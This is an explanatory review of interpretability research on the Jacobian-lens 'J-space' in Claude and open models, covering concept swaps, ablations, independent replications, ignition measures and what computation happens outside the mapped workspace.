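*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises the related possibility that the model represents both France and Paris with a general "Frenchness" direction. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could then combine "French" with "capital city" to get "Paris", without identifying the country as a separate step. Swapping out France would remove the Frenchness and change the answer, even though the model had not reasoned in two steps.

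Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by also swapping the answer words and varying the layers at which they applied each swap. If the intermediate's vector worked only through hidden answer content, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

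The reviewer considers this good evidence against the Frenchness explanation too. If the intermediate and the answer shared a direction, swapping either one should be about equally effective, but in the workspace layers, swapping the intermediate was much more effective. This is the typical case, but on some questions in another model the reviewer found the two swaps comparable, so models may rely on a shared direction when the facts are closely enough related.

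### Which part of a concept's representation matters?

A successful swap shows that J-lens vectors influence the answer, but other directions that encode the same concept might influence it just as much. The researchers therefore built representations of concepts without the J-lens and split each one into a J-space component and a remainder.

For the naming task, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" and a concept, recorded the activation just before its response, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 J-lens vectors closest to the resulting concept vector. This J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

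For the two-hop questions, they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the same intermediate in different ways and asked different questions about it. Because the questions varied, the average is unlikely to contain any one answer. After they subtracted the mean over all intermediates, a combination of 25 J-lens vectors typically explained 10–15% of the variance.

They then repeated the swaps with each part:

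| What the researchers exchanged | Naming task: new item among the top five answers | Two-hop questions: new answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The two columns use different criteria for success and a different set of questions from the 50 above. In both, the small J-space component has far more effect than the remainder, which holds most of the variance.

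In the naming task, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length before swapping them. A component with 6–7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so this scaling strengthened it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare what the two parts can do at equal strength, not how much each contributes in normal use. The injected-thought experiment partly addresses this limitation, because the remainder produced few correct reports even when the researchers injected it several times more strongly than the J-space component.

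The remainder's effect could be direct, or it could arise because later layers detect the concept and write it into the J-space. The last row of the table shows a test of this using clamping, which resets the relevant J-space coordinates, at every layer and position, to their values from a run without any intervention. This keeps the new concept out of the J-space. With the clamp, the remainder's effect disappeared in the naming task and fell from 28% to 6% on the two-hop questions, so most of it had gone through the J-space.

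But the clamp also keeps the old concept in place. When the remainder represents France but the clamped J-space still represents China, the answer may follow China even if the remainder contributes something of its own. The 6% figure shows only that the remainder can rarely override the J-space, so the remainder may still have some independent influence.

### Effects that do not occur in normal use

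An intervention can also work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. In a version with numbers, the network has three units, and its output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, while unit 2 is always zero. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Only unit 3 affects these outputs, because unit 1 is not part of the output formula and unit 2 adds zero.

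The activation's component along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for an input of 1 and (2.5, 2.5, 0) for an input of 5. Replacing the smaller component with the larger one changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output rises to 5. This direction has no effect on the output in normal use, even though the result makes it look as if the network stores its input there.

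*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from a real language model. Changing a single direction in one MLP layer reduced the gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers by 46.7%, but replacing the layer's entire output did not reduce it at all. Researchers disagree about whether such effects are always misleading.

This suspicion applies to J-lens vectors because of how researchers compute them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging Jacobians favours directions along which small changes grow strongly through the later layers and have similar effects across contexts. These directions can account for arbitrarily little of the variation in real activations. Because the method looks for influential directions regardless of their share of the variance, the large effect of a component with 7% of the variance is less surprising than it first seems.

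Other results suggest that the J-lens vectors in these experiments are not dormant. The intermediate concepts appear in the readout before any intervention, and ablating their vectors changes the output. Ablating a component that is always near zero would change almost nothing.

The arithmetic example provides evidence that does not depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Opus 4.5's activations over many prompts in which an intermediate result had a particular value. To change that value, they added the difference between two such averages to the model's activations, one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer when done around layer 71, changing 42 did so around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The J-lens shows each number entering the J-space at these same depths.

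### Broadcast

A single swap of France for China changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, which resembles the broadcast in global workspace theory. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the connections that produce this effect, both between layers and between token positions.

To test the route through the layers, the researchers fed vectors of equal length into the next layer's MLP, one at a time, and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. The MLPs amplified J-lens vectors no more than random ones in the early layers, but about ten times as strongly in the workspace layers. They amplified the directions that individual neurons write to about as much as random ones throughout, so they do not amplify everything the network produces.

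Sparse-autoencoder features followed the same pattern, and those that aligned more closely with a few J-lens vectors were amplified more. In the early workspace layers, the best-aligned 1% of features were amplified more than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the model's real workspace directions.

Some of the tenfold amplification probably comes from how the lens selects its vectors, since averaging Jacobians favours directions that grow. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers computed the early-layer vectors the same way and found no extra amplification there. The test is also somewhat artificial, because real activations contain many other components, which can change how an MLP responds to any one of them.

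To study the route between positions, the researchers examined attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each copy a different kind of information. They looked for heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy them without mixing up the words, and called the best 1% in the workspace layers broadcast heads. As a control, they repeated the search with a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which point in arbitrary directions but keep the same angles between them. No heads relayed the rotated vectors nearly as well, so the broadcast heads are suited to the actual directions of the J-lens vectors, not just to the angles between them.

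The researchers then switched off the broadcast heads and repeated the injected-thought experiment. The rate at which the model named the injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate, which rules out general damage as the cause. Ordinary text prediction changed little, with the model's top next token changing at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the random heads were off.

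This is strong evidence that a few heads carry J-space content from one position to another. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the task itself requires copying the injected concept from the user's message to the reply. The researchers did not report the same test on two-hop questions, where much of the computation might happen at a single position.

Broadcast also works differently in the brain, where recurrent loops send information back to the areas it came from and keep it active. In a transformer, information passes through the layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache call this near absence of recurrent activity a key difference.

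### Why do many swaps fail?

On the 50 two-hop questions, 46% of swaps failed on Haiku 4.5 and 30% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some of these failures may be near misses, since a swap counted as a failure even if the expected answer came second. When Gurnee and colleagues inspected failed swaps in a related experiment, the expected answer often appeared further down the model's ranking.

In that experiment, swaps failed mostly where the original concept's J-lens vector was weak before the swap. This can mean that the model uses the concept outside the J-space, or that it uses a workspace representation that does not line up with the J-lens vector for that word. Swaps rarely worked on small numbers, and the researchers could not tell which explanation applied to them.

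The J-lens has no single vector for a name that spans several tokens. When the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer, but swapping vectors that the researchers built for the full names changed it from "Russian" to "German". This problem cannot explain the failures on the 50 two-hop questions, though, because all of their intermediates are single tokens.

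Even a single-token word may capture only part of a concept. In models that process both images and text, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* found that interventions generally had stronger effects when they used more directions for each concept. But in Anthropic's two-hop experiment, combinations of 25 J-lens vectors did about as well as the vectors for the concepts' names (61% against 60%). If the vector for a name misses part of a concept, adding more J-lens vectors does not seem to capture the rest.

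Errors in the vectors could also be responsible. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* predicts that such errors will affect interventions more than readouts. An inaccurate vector removes only part of the old concept, and making the intervention stronger to compensate also strengthens the error.

Finally, the model may not need the intermediate on every question. It could have learned to associate spinning webs directly with having eight legs, or it could use two routes at once. He and Wu built a version of their small models with an extra route between the modules. Switching off the workspace in these models did so little damage that the workspace seemed almost unnecessary, but inserting a different message showed that the models were still using it. In a large pretrained model, researchers cannot list all the routes that might bypass an intervention.

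If the J-lens vectors are inaccurate, better ones should raise the success rate, but if the model reaches some answers by another route, the J-lens will miss that reasoning however accurate its vectors become. The 70% success rate does not show which explanation is correct, so it is not an estimate of how much of the model's reasoning goes through the J-space.

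## Do the findings hold in other models and under independent tests?

Nearly all of the causal evidence comes from Claude models. Only Anthropic can read or change Claude's activations, so outside researchers have to test the claims on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A successful replication shows that a finding is not unique to Claude, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because the open model may lack the structure, the replication may have used a weaker method, or the original claim may be wrong.

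### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the outside review that Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic published it with the commentary by Dehaene and Naccache.

Nanda separates four claims in the paper. He is convinced that models have what he calls a cognitive space, where they store some intermediate results while computing the next token. He also accepts that the J-lens gives access to this space, and does so better than the logit lens. He is only somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice, and he takes no strong position on whether the space resembles a global workspace. He is less sure of the finer details, such as where the space begins and how much it holds, because the evidence may have other explanations or not carry over to other models.

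Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia then fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens. The lens found the unspoken intermediate concepts in translation and typing-error prompts, and swaps also worked on the translation prompts. Swaps had a weak positive effect in the naming task. Scores on word associations looked poor, but Nanda counts this test as a success because his data allowed only one correct word per item and related words still ranked high. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, which he suspects was due to a mistake in the experiment or the limits of a weaker model.

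In Nanda's replication on Qwen, the two-hop questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer word directly always worked better. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better, which was the main evidence that the effect didn't come from a direction shared by related words such as France and Paris. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained many such related pairs. Even so, his replication supports the readouts better than the claim about stepwise reasoning, because the three tests that bear most directly on reasoning either failed or have another explanation.

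The replication also found a new effect in Qwen, whose vocabulary contains single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Four of these tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean", appeared in the readout when a sentence was ambiguous. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," but when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, a typical reply listed the health benefits of eggs. They chose the prompts by hand and used only two for each kind of task, so Nanda calls the result preliminary. If it holds, what the J-lens can show depends partly on which phrases are single tokens in a model's vocabulary.

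### Why should the lens work at all?

Nanda argues from first principles that something like a cognitive space should exist. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass through its layers has to store the intermediate result, 7, and one layer can pass it to later layers only through the residual stream.

Many parts of the network may produce or use the same concept. If they all use one direction for it, each part can read what any other part has written. A shared direction has no such benefit for a concept that only passes from one particular circuit to another, so the model may store that concept along some other direction.

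Nanda offers two explanations for why the shared direction would be related to words. The first is that a model often uses a concept by saying it, perhaps after attention has moved it to a later position, and a derivative averaged over many texts reflects this use. The second, which is more speculative, is based on training. The parts of the network must use the same direction, but it hardly matters which one. Training updates from different prompts push the direction in different ways and largely cancel out, but updates toward the word's output vector keep recurring and eventually determine the direction.

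On this account, the J-lens only approximates the cognitive space. It should miss concepts that have no token of their own, such as the number 22 in a model that splits numbers into digits, and it should sometimes list words that correspond to nothing important. Nanda therefore recommends it for generating hypotheses. He would use it at the start of an investigation to find explanations he had not thought of, and then look for other evidence. He expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens were no help in a given case. He considers it about as useful and as limited as sparse autoencoders, but thinks it takes fewer resources to make.

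### Smaller open models

The code repository *JLence* describes a reproduction on four smaller models (Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B) in which five of six findings held up. The code is a new implementation based on a written description of the method.

One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In the larger Gemma model, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, with "France" close behind. The logit lens ranked "Paris" first six layers later. Swapping France for China also changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency together.

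The swap was not reliably more specific in models with more parameters. A control experiment tested it on questions about Germany, whose answers should stay the same if the swap affects only France. They did in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the probability of "Berlin" fell from 48% to below 1%. In the largest model, "Beijing" became the most likely answer for the capital of Germany, at 72%. The swap there seems to have replaced something like "European country" with "China".

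Selectivity, the finding that the J-space matters for flexible reasoning and much less for routine text production, did not reproduce. When Anthropic's researchers swapped Spanish for French in Claude's J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in Spanish. After the same kind of swap, the open models also continued in French. *JLence* reports a similar failure for ablation. Removing 40 J-space directions from the larger Gemma model lowered its multi-step reasoning score by 35.6%, while removing 40 random directions lowered it by 31.8%.

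*JLence* attributes this to model size, which may be right, but the ablation methods also differed. The ablation on Gemma removed the same directions from every activation, while Anthropic chose the active J-lens vectors separately for each one. A fixed set inevitably removes some directions that are irrelevant to a given activation and leaves others that matter. A fair test of the size explanation would use Anthropic's procedure on small models.

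The J-lens failed most clearly in an independent test on GPT-2, which measured how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the token that the model was about to output. In the 124-million-parameter version, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In the 355-million-parameter version, it did better at one layer of 23, by a single rank. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens also does worse on this measure in Claude, so the GPT-2 result does not contradict their findings.

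A second, more relevant measure in the same test compared the probabilities that each lens gave to the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens also did worse on this measure, by a factor of several thousand on the smaller model. But predicting the next words of a text is different from detecting an unspoken step in a calculation, and the test included no questions with such a step. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens. These results are a good reason not to use the J-lens to forecast GPT-2's output, but they do not show whether GPT-2 has a cognitive space.

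### Hoel's objection about the layers

Gurnee and colleagues found three blocks of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing J-lens vectors across depths. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel doubts that this structure is general. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he cites an analysis in which someone at the company Prime Intellect applied Anthropic's code to a range of open models. These models did not show the sharp three-part pattern, and some had more than three blocks. Hoel notes that this was not an exact replication and says he does not want to rely on it heavily.

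He argues that many of these models hold conversations about as well as Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who thinks Claude is conscious because it has a workspace must treat a model without one differently, even though the two behave alike. The blocks are therefore a poor basis for any claim about consciousness.

Nanda's replication partly supports Hoel. In Qwen 3.6 27B, he found similar blocks with less clear edges, and the workspace seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. Swaps and readouts still worked to some extent, so they do not seem to depend on sharp boundaries. "Workspace layers" may be a convenient name for a range of depths, but the range for one model cannot be assumed to apply to another.

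Hoel's more fundamental objection is that the J-lens selects representations for their effect on what the model says, so finding that they are reportable is not a discovery. He thinks that properties such as use in reasoning then follow almost automatically. Only the workspace's upper boundary keeps it from including the output itself, and Anthropic's researchers admit they drew that boundary after looking at the data.

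If Hoel is right that the other properties come with reportability, any model that has reportability should also have the others. Tests on models with a different architecture provide some evidence on whether this is true.

### Models that run in loops

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiments on two looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times for each token. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, sixteen times in these experiments. Wang and Reid used Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer, for comparison.

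To fit a lens, the researchers treated every repetition of a layer as a separate layer, so Ouro counted as a 192-layer network. A lens aimed at the final output showed little except punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop were far more informative. For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", these lenses showed "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second.

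Ouro's training explains the difference. Its developers trained the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token, so each loop ends with something close to an output, and the following loop builds its own internal representation from that. The average Jacobian cannot carry "Italy" from one loop to the next, although the concept is present in both.

The same boundary also limits interventions. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept only in the second loop, the model's answer matched the new concept in 21% of trials. The swap often worked at first, but the later loops restored the original answer. Swapping the concept in all of the last three loops raised the rate to 38%.

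In Huginn, each lens works only for about two repetitions before its target. Lenses aimed at different repetitions all show the same answer, for instance "Tokyo" from the second or third repetition to the last. Huginn evidently works the answer out again each time from the encoded prompt, which it feeds back in at every repetition, rather than keeping the answer in memory. When the researchers cut off this input halfway through, the answer's typical rank in the readout fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to chance. Looping the layers therefore does not by itself produce the self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and Naccache find missing in Claude.

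| Test | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming task: swapped-in item among the top five answers | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Model names an injected concept | In most trials | Never | 31% | Never |
| Two-hop questions: answer follows the swapped intermediate | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Same swap across several kinds of question | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

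Huginn is the best of these models at reporting a swapped item and among the worst at everything else. Weak ability explains part of this, since it answered only 28% of the two-hop questions correctly even without a swap. Qwen is a better counterexample to Hoel, because swaps worked about as often in Qwen as in Claude, yet Qwen never named an injected concept. Evidently, a model that can do one of reporting, reasoning and noticing an injected concept cannot necessarily do the others, though Hoel's point about the upper boundary still holds.

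### Size, architecture or method?

The evidence that model size explains these differences is mixed. Using the next-token measure from the GPT-2 test, *JLence* found that the logit lens did about as well as the J-lens in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the 7-billion-parameter one, the J-lens did better in the middle layers, matching the model's prediction in 10.7% of cases at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. Together with the J-lens's failure on GPT-2, these results suggest that its advantage grows with size. But in Claude, which is presumably much larger, the J-lens falls behind again. Size also doesn't explain why Ouro could sometimes name injected concepts when a Qwen model ten times larger could not.

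Model size remains a plausible explanation for the differing results on selectivity. Wang and Reid found that in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the language of a passage shows up in the readout only when the task requires it. However, they tested readouts, while the failures in smaller models came from interventions.

Architecture clearly affects where a lens can read and how long a swap lasts, but it is uncertain whether it affects what the models can do. Wang and Reid think Ouro can name injected concepts because it was trained at every loop, but they had only one model of each kind, and the models also differ in size and training data.

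Differences in method are easier to show, because two groups worked on the same Qwen model. In the naming task, Nanda found a weak effect, while Wang and Reid got the new item into the top five in 69% of trials. Nanda fitted his lens on 25 prompts, and Wang and Reid fitted theirs on 1,000. Wang and Reid do not report how their 52% on two-hop questions compares with swapping the answer directly. Their result looks like a successful replication, but Nanda's explanation, that the model represents the two facts along a shared direction, could also apply to it.

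The choice of intervention can also reverse a conclusion. Removing a single concept's direction in Ouro's second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation left only 6 of them correct. The later loops can apparently restore one missing direction but not ten.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Wang and Reid measured how many words from a list the models held at once, and compared their results of 0.7 to 2.4 with a figure of about 25 for Claude. But that figure was the number of active J-lens vectors, and the comparable count of unrelated words was about six. When Wang and Reid used a method closer to Anthropic's way of rebuilding activations, their counts rose to between 2.0 and 4.9, so the gap is much smaller than it first appears.

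Wang and Reid suggest that the lens cannot detect content that isn't influencing the next token, which would explain why it failed to show concepts the models were prompted to think about. This claim seems too strong. The Jacobian is an average over other texts and later positions, so a concept can appear in the readout even if the model doesn't use it in the current prompt. In Claude, the lens did show citrus fruits that the model was thinking about while it copied an unrelated sentence.

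### Which parts of the Jacobian carry the signal?

Another possible reason for weak results is the averaging itself. Yan and colleagues, who found that a lens built from the strongest 20% of position pairs reads intermediate concepts in more places, measured the strength of each pair as

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)‖²

This is large if a small change at position t in layer ℓ has a large effect on the final activation at position t′. Total strength falls with depth, since fewer layers remain to amplify a change, and it becomes concentrated in fewer pairs of positions.

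The gain from leaving out the weak pairs varies a lot between tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the number of places where the intermediate concept appeared rose from 40.1 to 48.4 per prompt for translation and from 12.8 to 17.4 for arithmetic, but fell slightly from 16.6 to 16.4 for two-hop questions. If the same is true of larger models, leaving out the weak pairs might make some of the failed arithmetic tests succeed, but it would do little to clarify the ambiguous two-hop results. The count measures how widely a concept appears in the readout, so it doesn't show whether swaps along the new vectors would work better.

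### Does anything ignite?

When a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, it sets off a sudden, self-amplifying burst of brain activity about a quarter of a second later, which neuroscientists call ignition. A slightly weaker stimulus produces a local response that dies away. Dehaene and Naccache propose testing a model for ignition by showing it an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the model shows ignition, its early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should switch on abruptly. Repeated trials at the threshold should split into two groups, with few cases in between. Anthropic's experiment with blended country names resembles the first part of this proposal, but nobody seems to have tried the second.

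Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measures something related in 12 models without using the J-lens. He trained a linear probe at every layer to detect a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and plotted the probe's accuracy against depth. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the result:

accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ₀ is the layer at the middle of the rise, and β, the Ignition Index, is the steepness of the rise. The index averaged 130.0 in standard transformers and 68.7 in Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism. Rahbar takes this as evidence that attention provides something like a global broadcast. When the labels were randomly shuffled, the index dropped from 113.1 to 11.8 on average, so it depends on real linguistic information.

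It is less clear that the index measures ignition. Ignition is a sudden change as the stimulus gets stronger, while the index describes a sudden change from one layer to the next. Rahbar predicted that clearer input would make the curve steeper, but it did not. Several models had their steepest curves on badly corrupted text. The index also did not rise steadily with model size.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the rise spans about 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 layers for the standard transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. Probes can only measure whole layers, so both would be jumps between neighbouring layers. Nearly a quarter of the fits reached the upper steepness limit of 300, although the gap between the two groups remained when Rahbar excluded them.

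Whether Huginn appears to have ignition depends heavily on how ignition is defined. Its index was 111.0 across depth and 234.8 across repetitions of the loop, which suggests strong ignition. But in Wang and Reid's version of Anthropic's test, the switch was absent from the part of Huginn that they could read. The switch was sharp in Qwen and gradual in Ouro, and further training on reasoning made Ouro's considerably sharper without any change to its architecture.

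### Forwarding an answer or working one out

Unlike these tests, He and Wu's transplant test can directly show which part of a model does the reasoning, because it distinguishes a module that combines a message with its own records from one that forwards a finished answer.

They designed their main model, which has only 6.9 million parameters, for this purpose. One module has records of who holds each object, another has records of where each person is, and two others have no records and only compete to send messages. For each word of the answer, the modules go through four rounds in which they write messages and all receive the same weighted mixture of them. The output has no direct access to this shared workspace.

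The model correctly answered 98% of new questions that needed both kinds of record. Switching off the workspace cut its accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but cut its accuracy on questions that needed only one kind by at most 2.3 points.

When the researchers inserted the message from a prompt in which Bill, not Jeff, has the football, the model answered "hospital" (the combined answer) in 97% of cases, "kitchen" (the forwarded answer) in 1.0% and "room" (the original answer) in 0.7%.

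He and Wu also found that the message works by changing whose record the location module looks up. The module finds a record by sending a query to its memory. When they left the new message in place but restored the module's original query, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they inserted only the new query, the model produced the same output as after the full transplant, again in 2,047 cases.

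A network can have a workspace without reasoning through it, and ordinary tests are not enough to rule this out. Two further models had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the workspace, but in the transplant test, one gave the forwarded answer in 511 cases and the other gave the combined answer in all 512. In a separate design, where a single module could read every record, the workspace was almost unused, and 2,017 of 2,048 answers stayed correct without it.

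The step up to ordinary language models is large. He and Wu tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to write down a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This suggests the test can work in a pretrained model, but the researchers knew where the message was because the model had written it out as text.

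In a model such as Claude, researchers would first have to insert the J-space content from one prompt into another and ask questions whose answers depend on whether the model ignores, forwards or combines that content. Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic swaps come close to this, because the model kept calculating with the inserted number instead of repeating it.

The test does not yet cover the components that read the inserted content. Researchers would need to find the attention heads or MLPs that use this content, show that the old answer returns when these components receive their original inputs, and show that changing only those inputs is enough to produce the new answer. A positive result would still apply only to the transplanted content, and a negative result would be even weaker evidence, because a large model could restore the original answer through many other routes.

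## What does the model do outside the mapped structure?

The few J-lens vectors active at any moment account for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations, so much of the model's computation may happen outside them. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this indirectly by changing or removing J-space content and looking for tasks the model could still do.

### Visible but unused

One experiment used short passages whose language was obvious but never named. Given a Spanish passage, the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question.

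After the swap, the model identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answer for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the named language and the answers that depended on it in essentially every trial, but had little effect on continuing the text or detecting the foreign sentence.

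"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. Changing it while the model was writing Spanish made no difference to the language the model used, although an observer who saw the word might reasonably conclude that the model was using it to choose the language. Content can therefore be visible in the J-space and play no part in the task at hand.

The experiment is limited because the researchers changed only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have drawn on the passage's original content when it continued the text. The separation may also be specific to larger models, since the small open models in *JLence* switched to French when they continued the text.

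Whether the model uses a concept can also depend on the layer. In another test, 63 sentences each implied a concept without naming it, as croissants and the Louvre imply France. The model had to name either the implied concept or a different one from the same category. Removing the implied concept's J-lens vector at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name it. But when the model was supposed to name a different concept, the removal made it about five times as likely to name the implied one. The representation at these early layers seems to help the model avoid naming the implied concept.

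### In use but invisible

A model must track the length of the current line to continue a text with a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the line's length, or give the first letter of that number.

When the model continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, and there were essentially no numbers in the J-space. When it had to state the length of a line in one passage, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. When it had to give the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for "forty", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The two answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line break stayed where it was.

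The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because swapping two vectors does almost nothing if neither is active. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly while the readout showed no numbers, so it must have been using some measure of length that the J-lens did not show. A model can therefore use information without it appearing in the J-space, though the same information can appear there when a question requires it.

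A further experiment directly detected information about a text's actual properties outside the J-space. The researchers built probes for four properties, such as whether code is in Python or a sentence is in the past tense, and removed the J-space component from each probe. When they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readout but the probe's score hardly changed, which suggests that the J-space held the imagined property. Real examples of the four properties raised the probe scores by three to six standard deviations. A sentence that really was in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

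Even when the J-lens shows the steps of a calculation, some of the computation happens outside the J-space. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers split each of Sonnet 4.5's activations into a few J-lens vectors and a remainder, then traced how these influenced one another. The number 21 appeared in the J-space already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

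The multiplication was partly visible. The number 2 never appeared as a J-lens vector, but "doubled" did, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Most of the influence on the answer still passed through the remainders. The details are uncertain because an activation can be split into J-lens vectors in many ways, and the search sometimes picks a related word before finding the right one.

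Sparse autoencoders show some of what else is in the remainder. Many of the features that don't align with any small set of J-lens vectors track details of the text, such as the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, or a section heading in an academic paper. A model needs these details to write correctly, but it rarely needs to write about them.

### Removing the J-space

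Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position to see which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole. They kept the vector for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing it might have just stopped the model from saying the answer. They ran the ablation at three strengths, which covered different ranges of layers. The strongest reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero but changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less.

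The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score stays at or near normal, even with the heaviest ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score falls well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Two-step questions, summaries, sonnets, translation, analogies, trivia questions, decoding a Caesar cipher |
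| Score depends on whether the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems, answered directly or with written reasoning |

With its J-space removed, the model can still parse, classify and extract. It has trouble when it must infer something from the context and then use that inference. In ordinary text, it stays fluent but its predictions become generic. For instance, it no longer uses the nationality of the botanist behind a species name to predict what comes next.

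The researchers describe the surviving tasks as needing only shallow classification, comparison or factual recall. That doesn't quite fit the results, because trivia questions also test factual recall and the model did badly on them. One difference is that the right answer to a multiple-choice question is listed among the options, while the model has to produce the answer to a trivia question itself.

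The difference between the two groups of tasks may also be partly due to the method, because the ablation spares likely next words. In sentiment classification, the answer is usually among the likely next words, so the ablation does not remove it. In a sonnet, the rhyme word that the model plans to use is not yet a likely next word, so the ablation can remove it.

On the mathematics problems, writing out the steps made the model much more resistant to the ablation. A model that answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly has to hold 21 and then 42 internally. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21" first, it can read the 21 back from the text, and each new step needs only a short computation. The researchers interpret this as the written text holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

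The damage was more moderate in an open model. Wang and Reid removed ten J-space directions from Qwen3.6-27B, and 64% of its answers remained correct, compared with 97% in a control. Removing only the concept the question was about left 72% correct, so removing the other directions did little further damage. The tasks differed from Anthropic's, but in Qwen, too, the J-space matters and many answers remain correct without it.

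### Concepts that the model denies

In *Models are blind outside the J-space; NLAs aren't* (2026), Pranav Viswanath tried to read the rest of the activation with another tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a trained system that describes an activation in sentences and is scored on how well it rebuilds the activation from them. Anthropic had released one for the open model Llama-3.3-70B.

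Viswanath made vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephants" and fitted a J-lens to the model. He then split each concept vector into the part that lay along the strongest directions of the average Jacobian and the part that did not. He scaled both parts to the same length, injected them separately, asked the model whether it noticed a thought, and compared its reply with the NLA's description.

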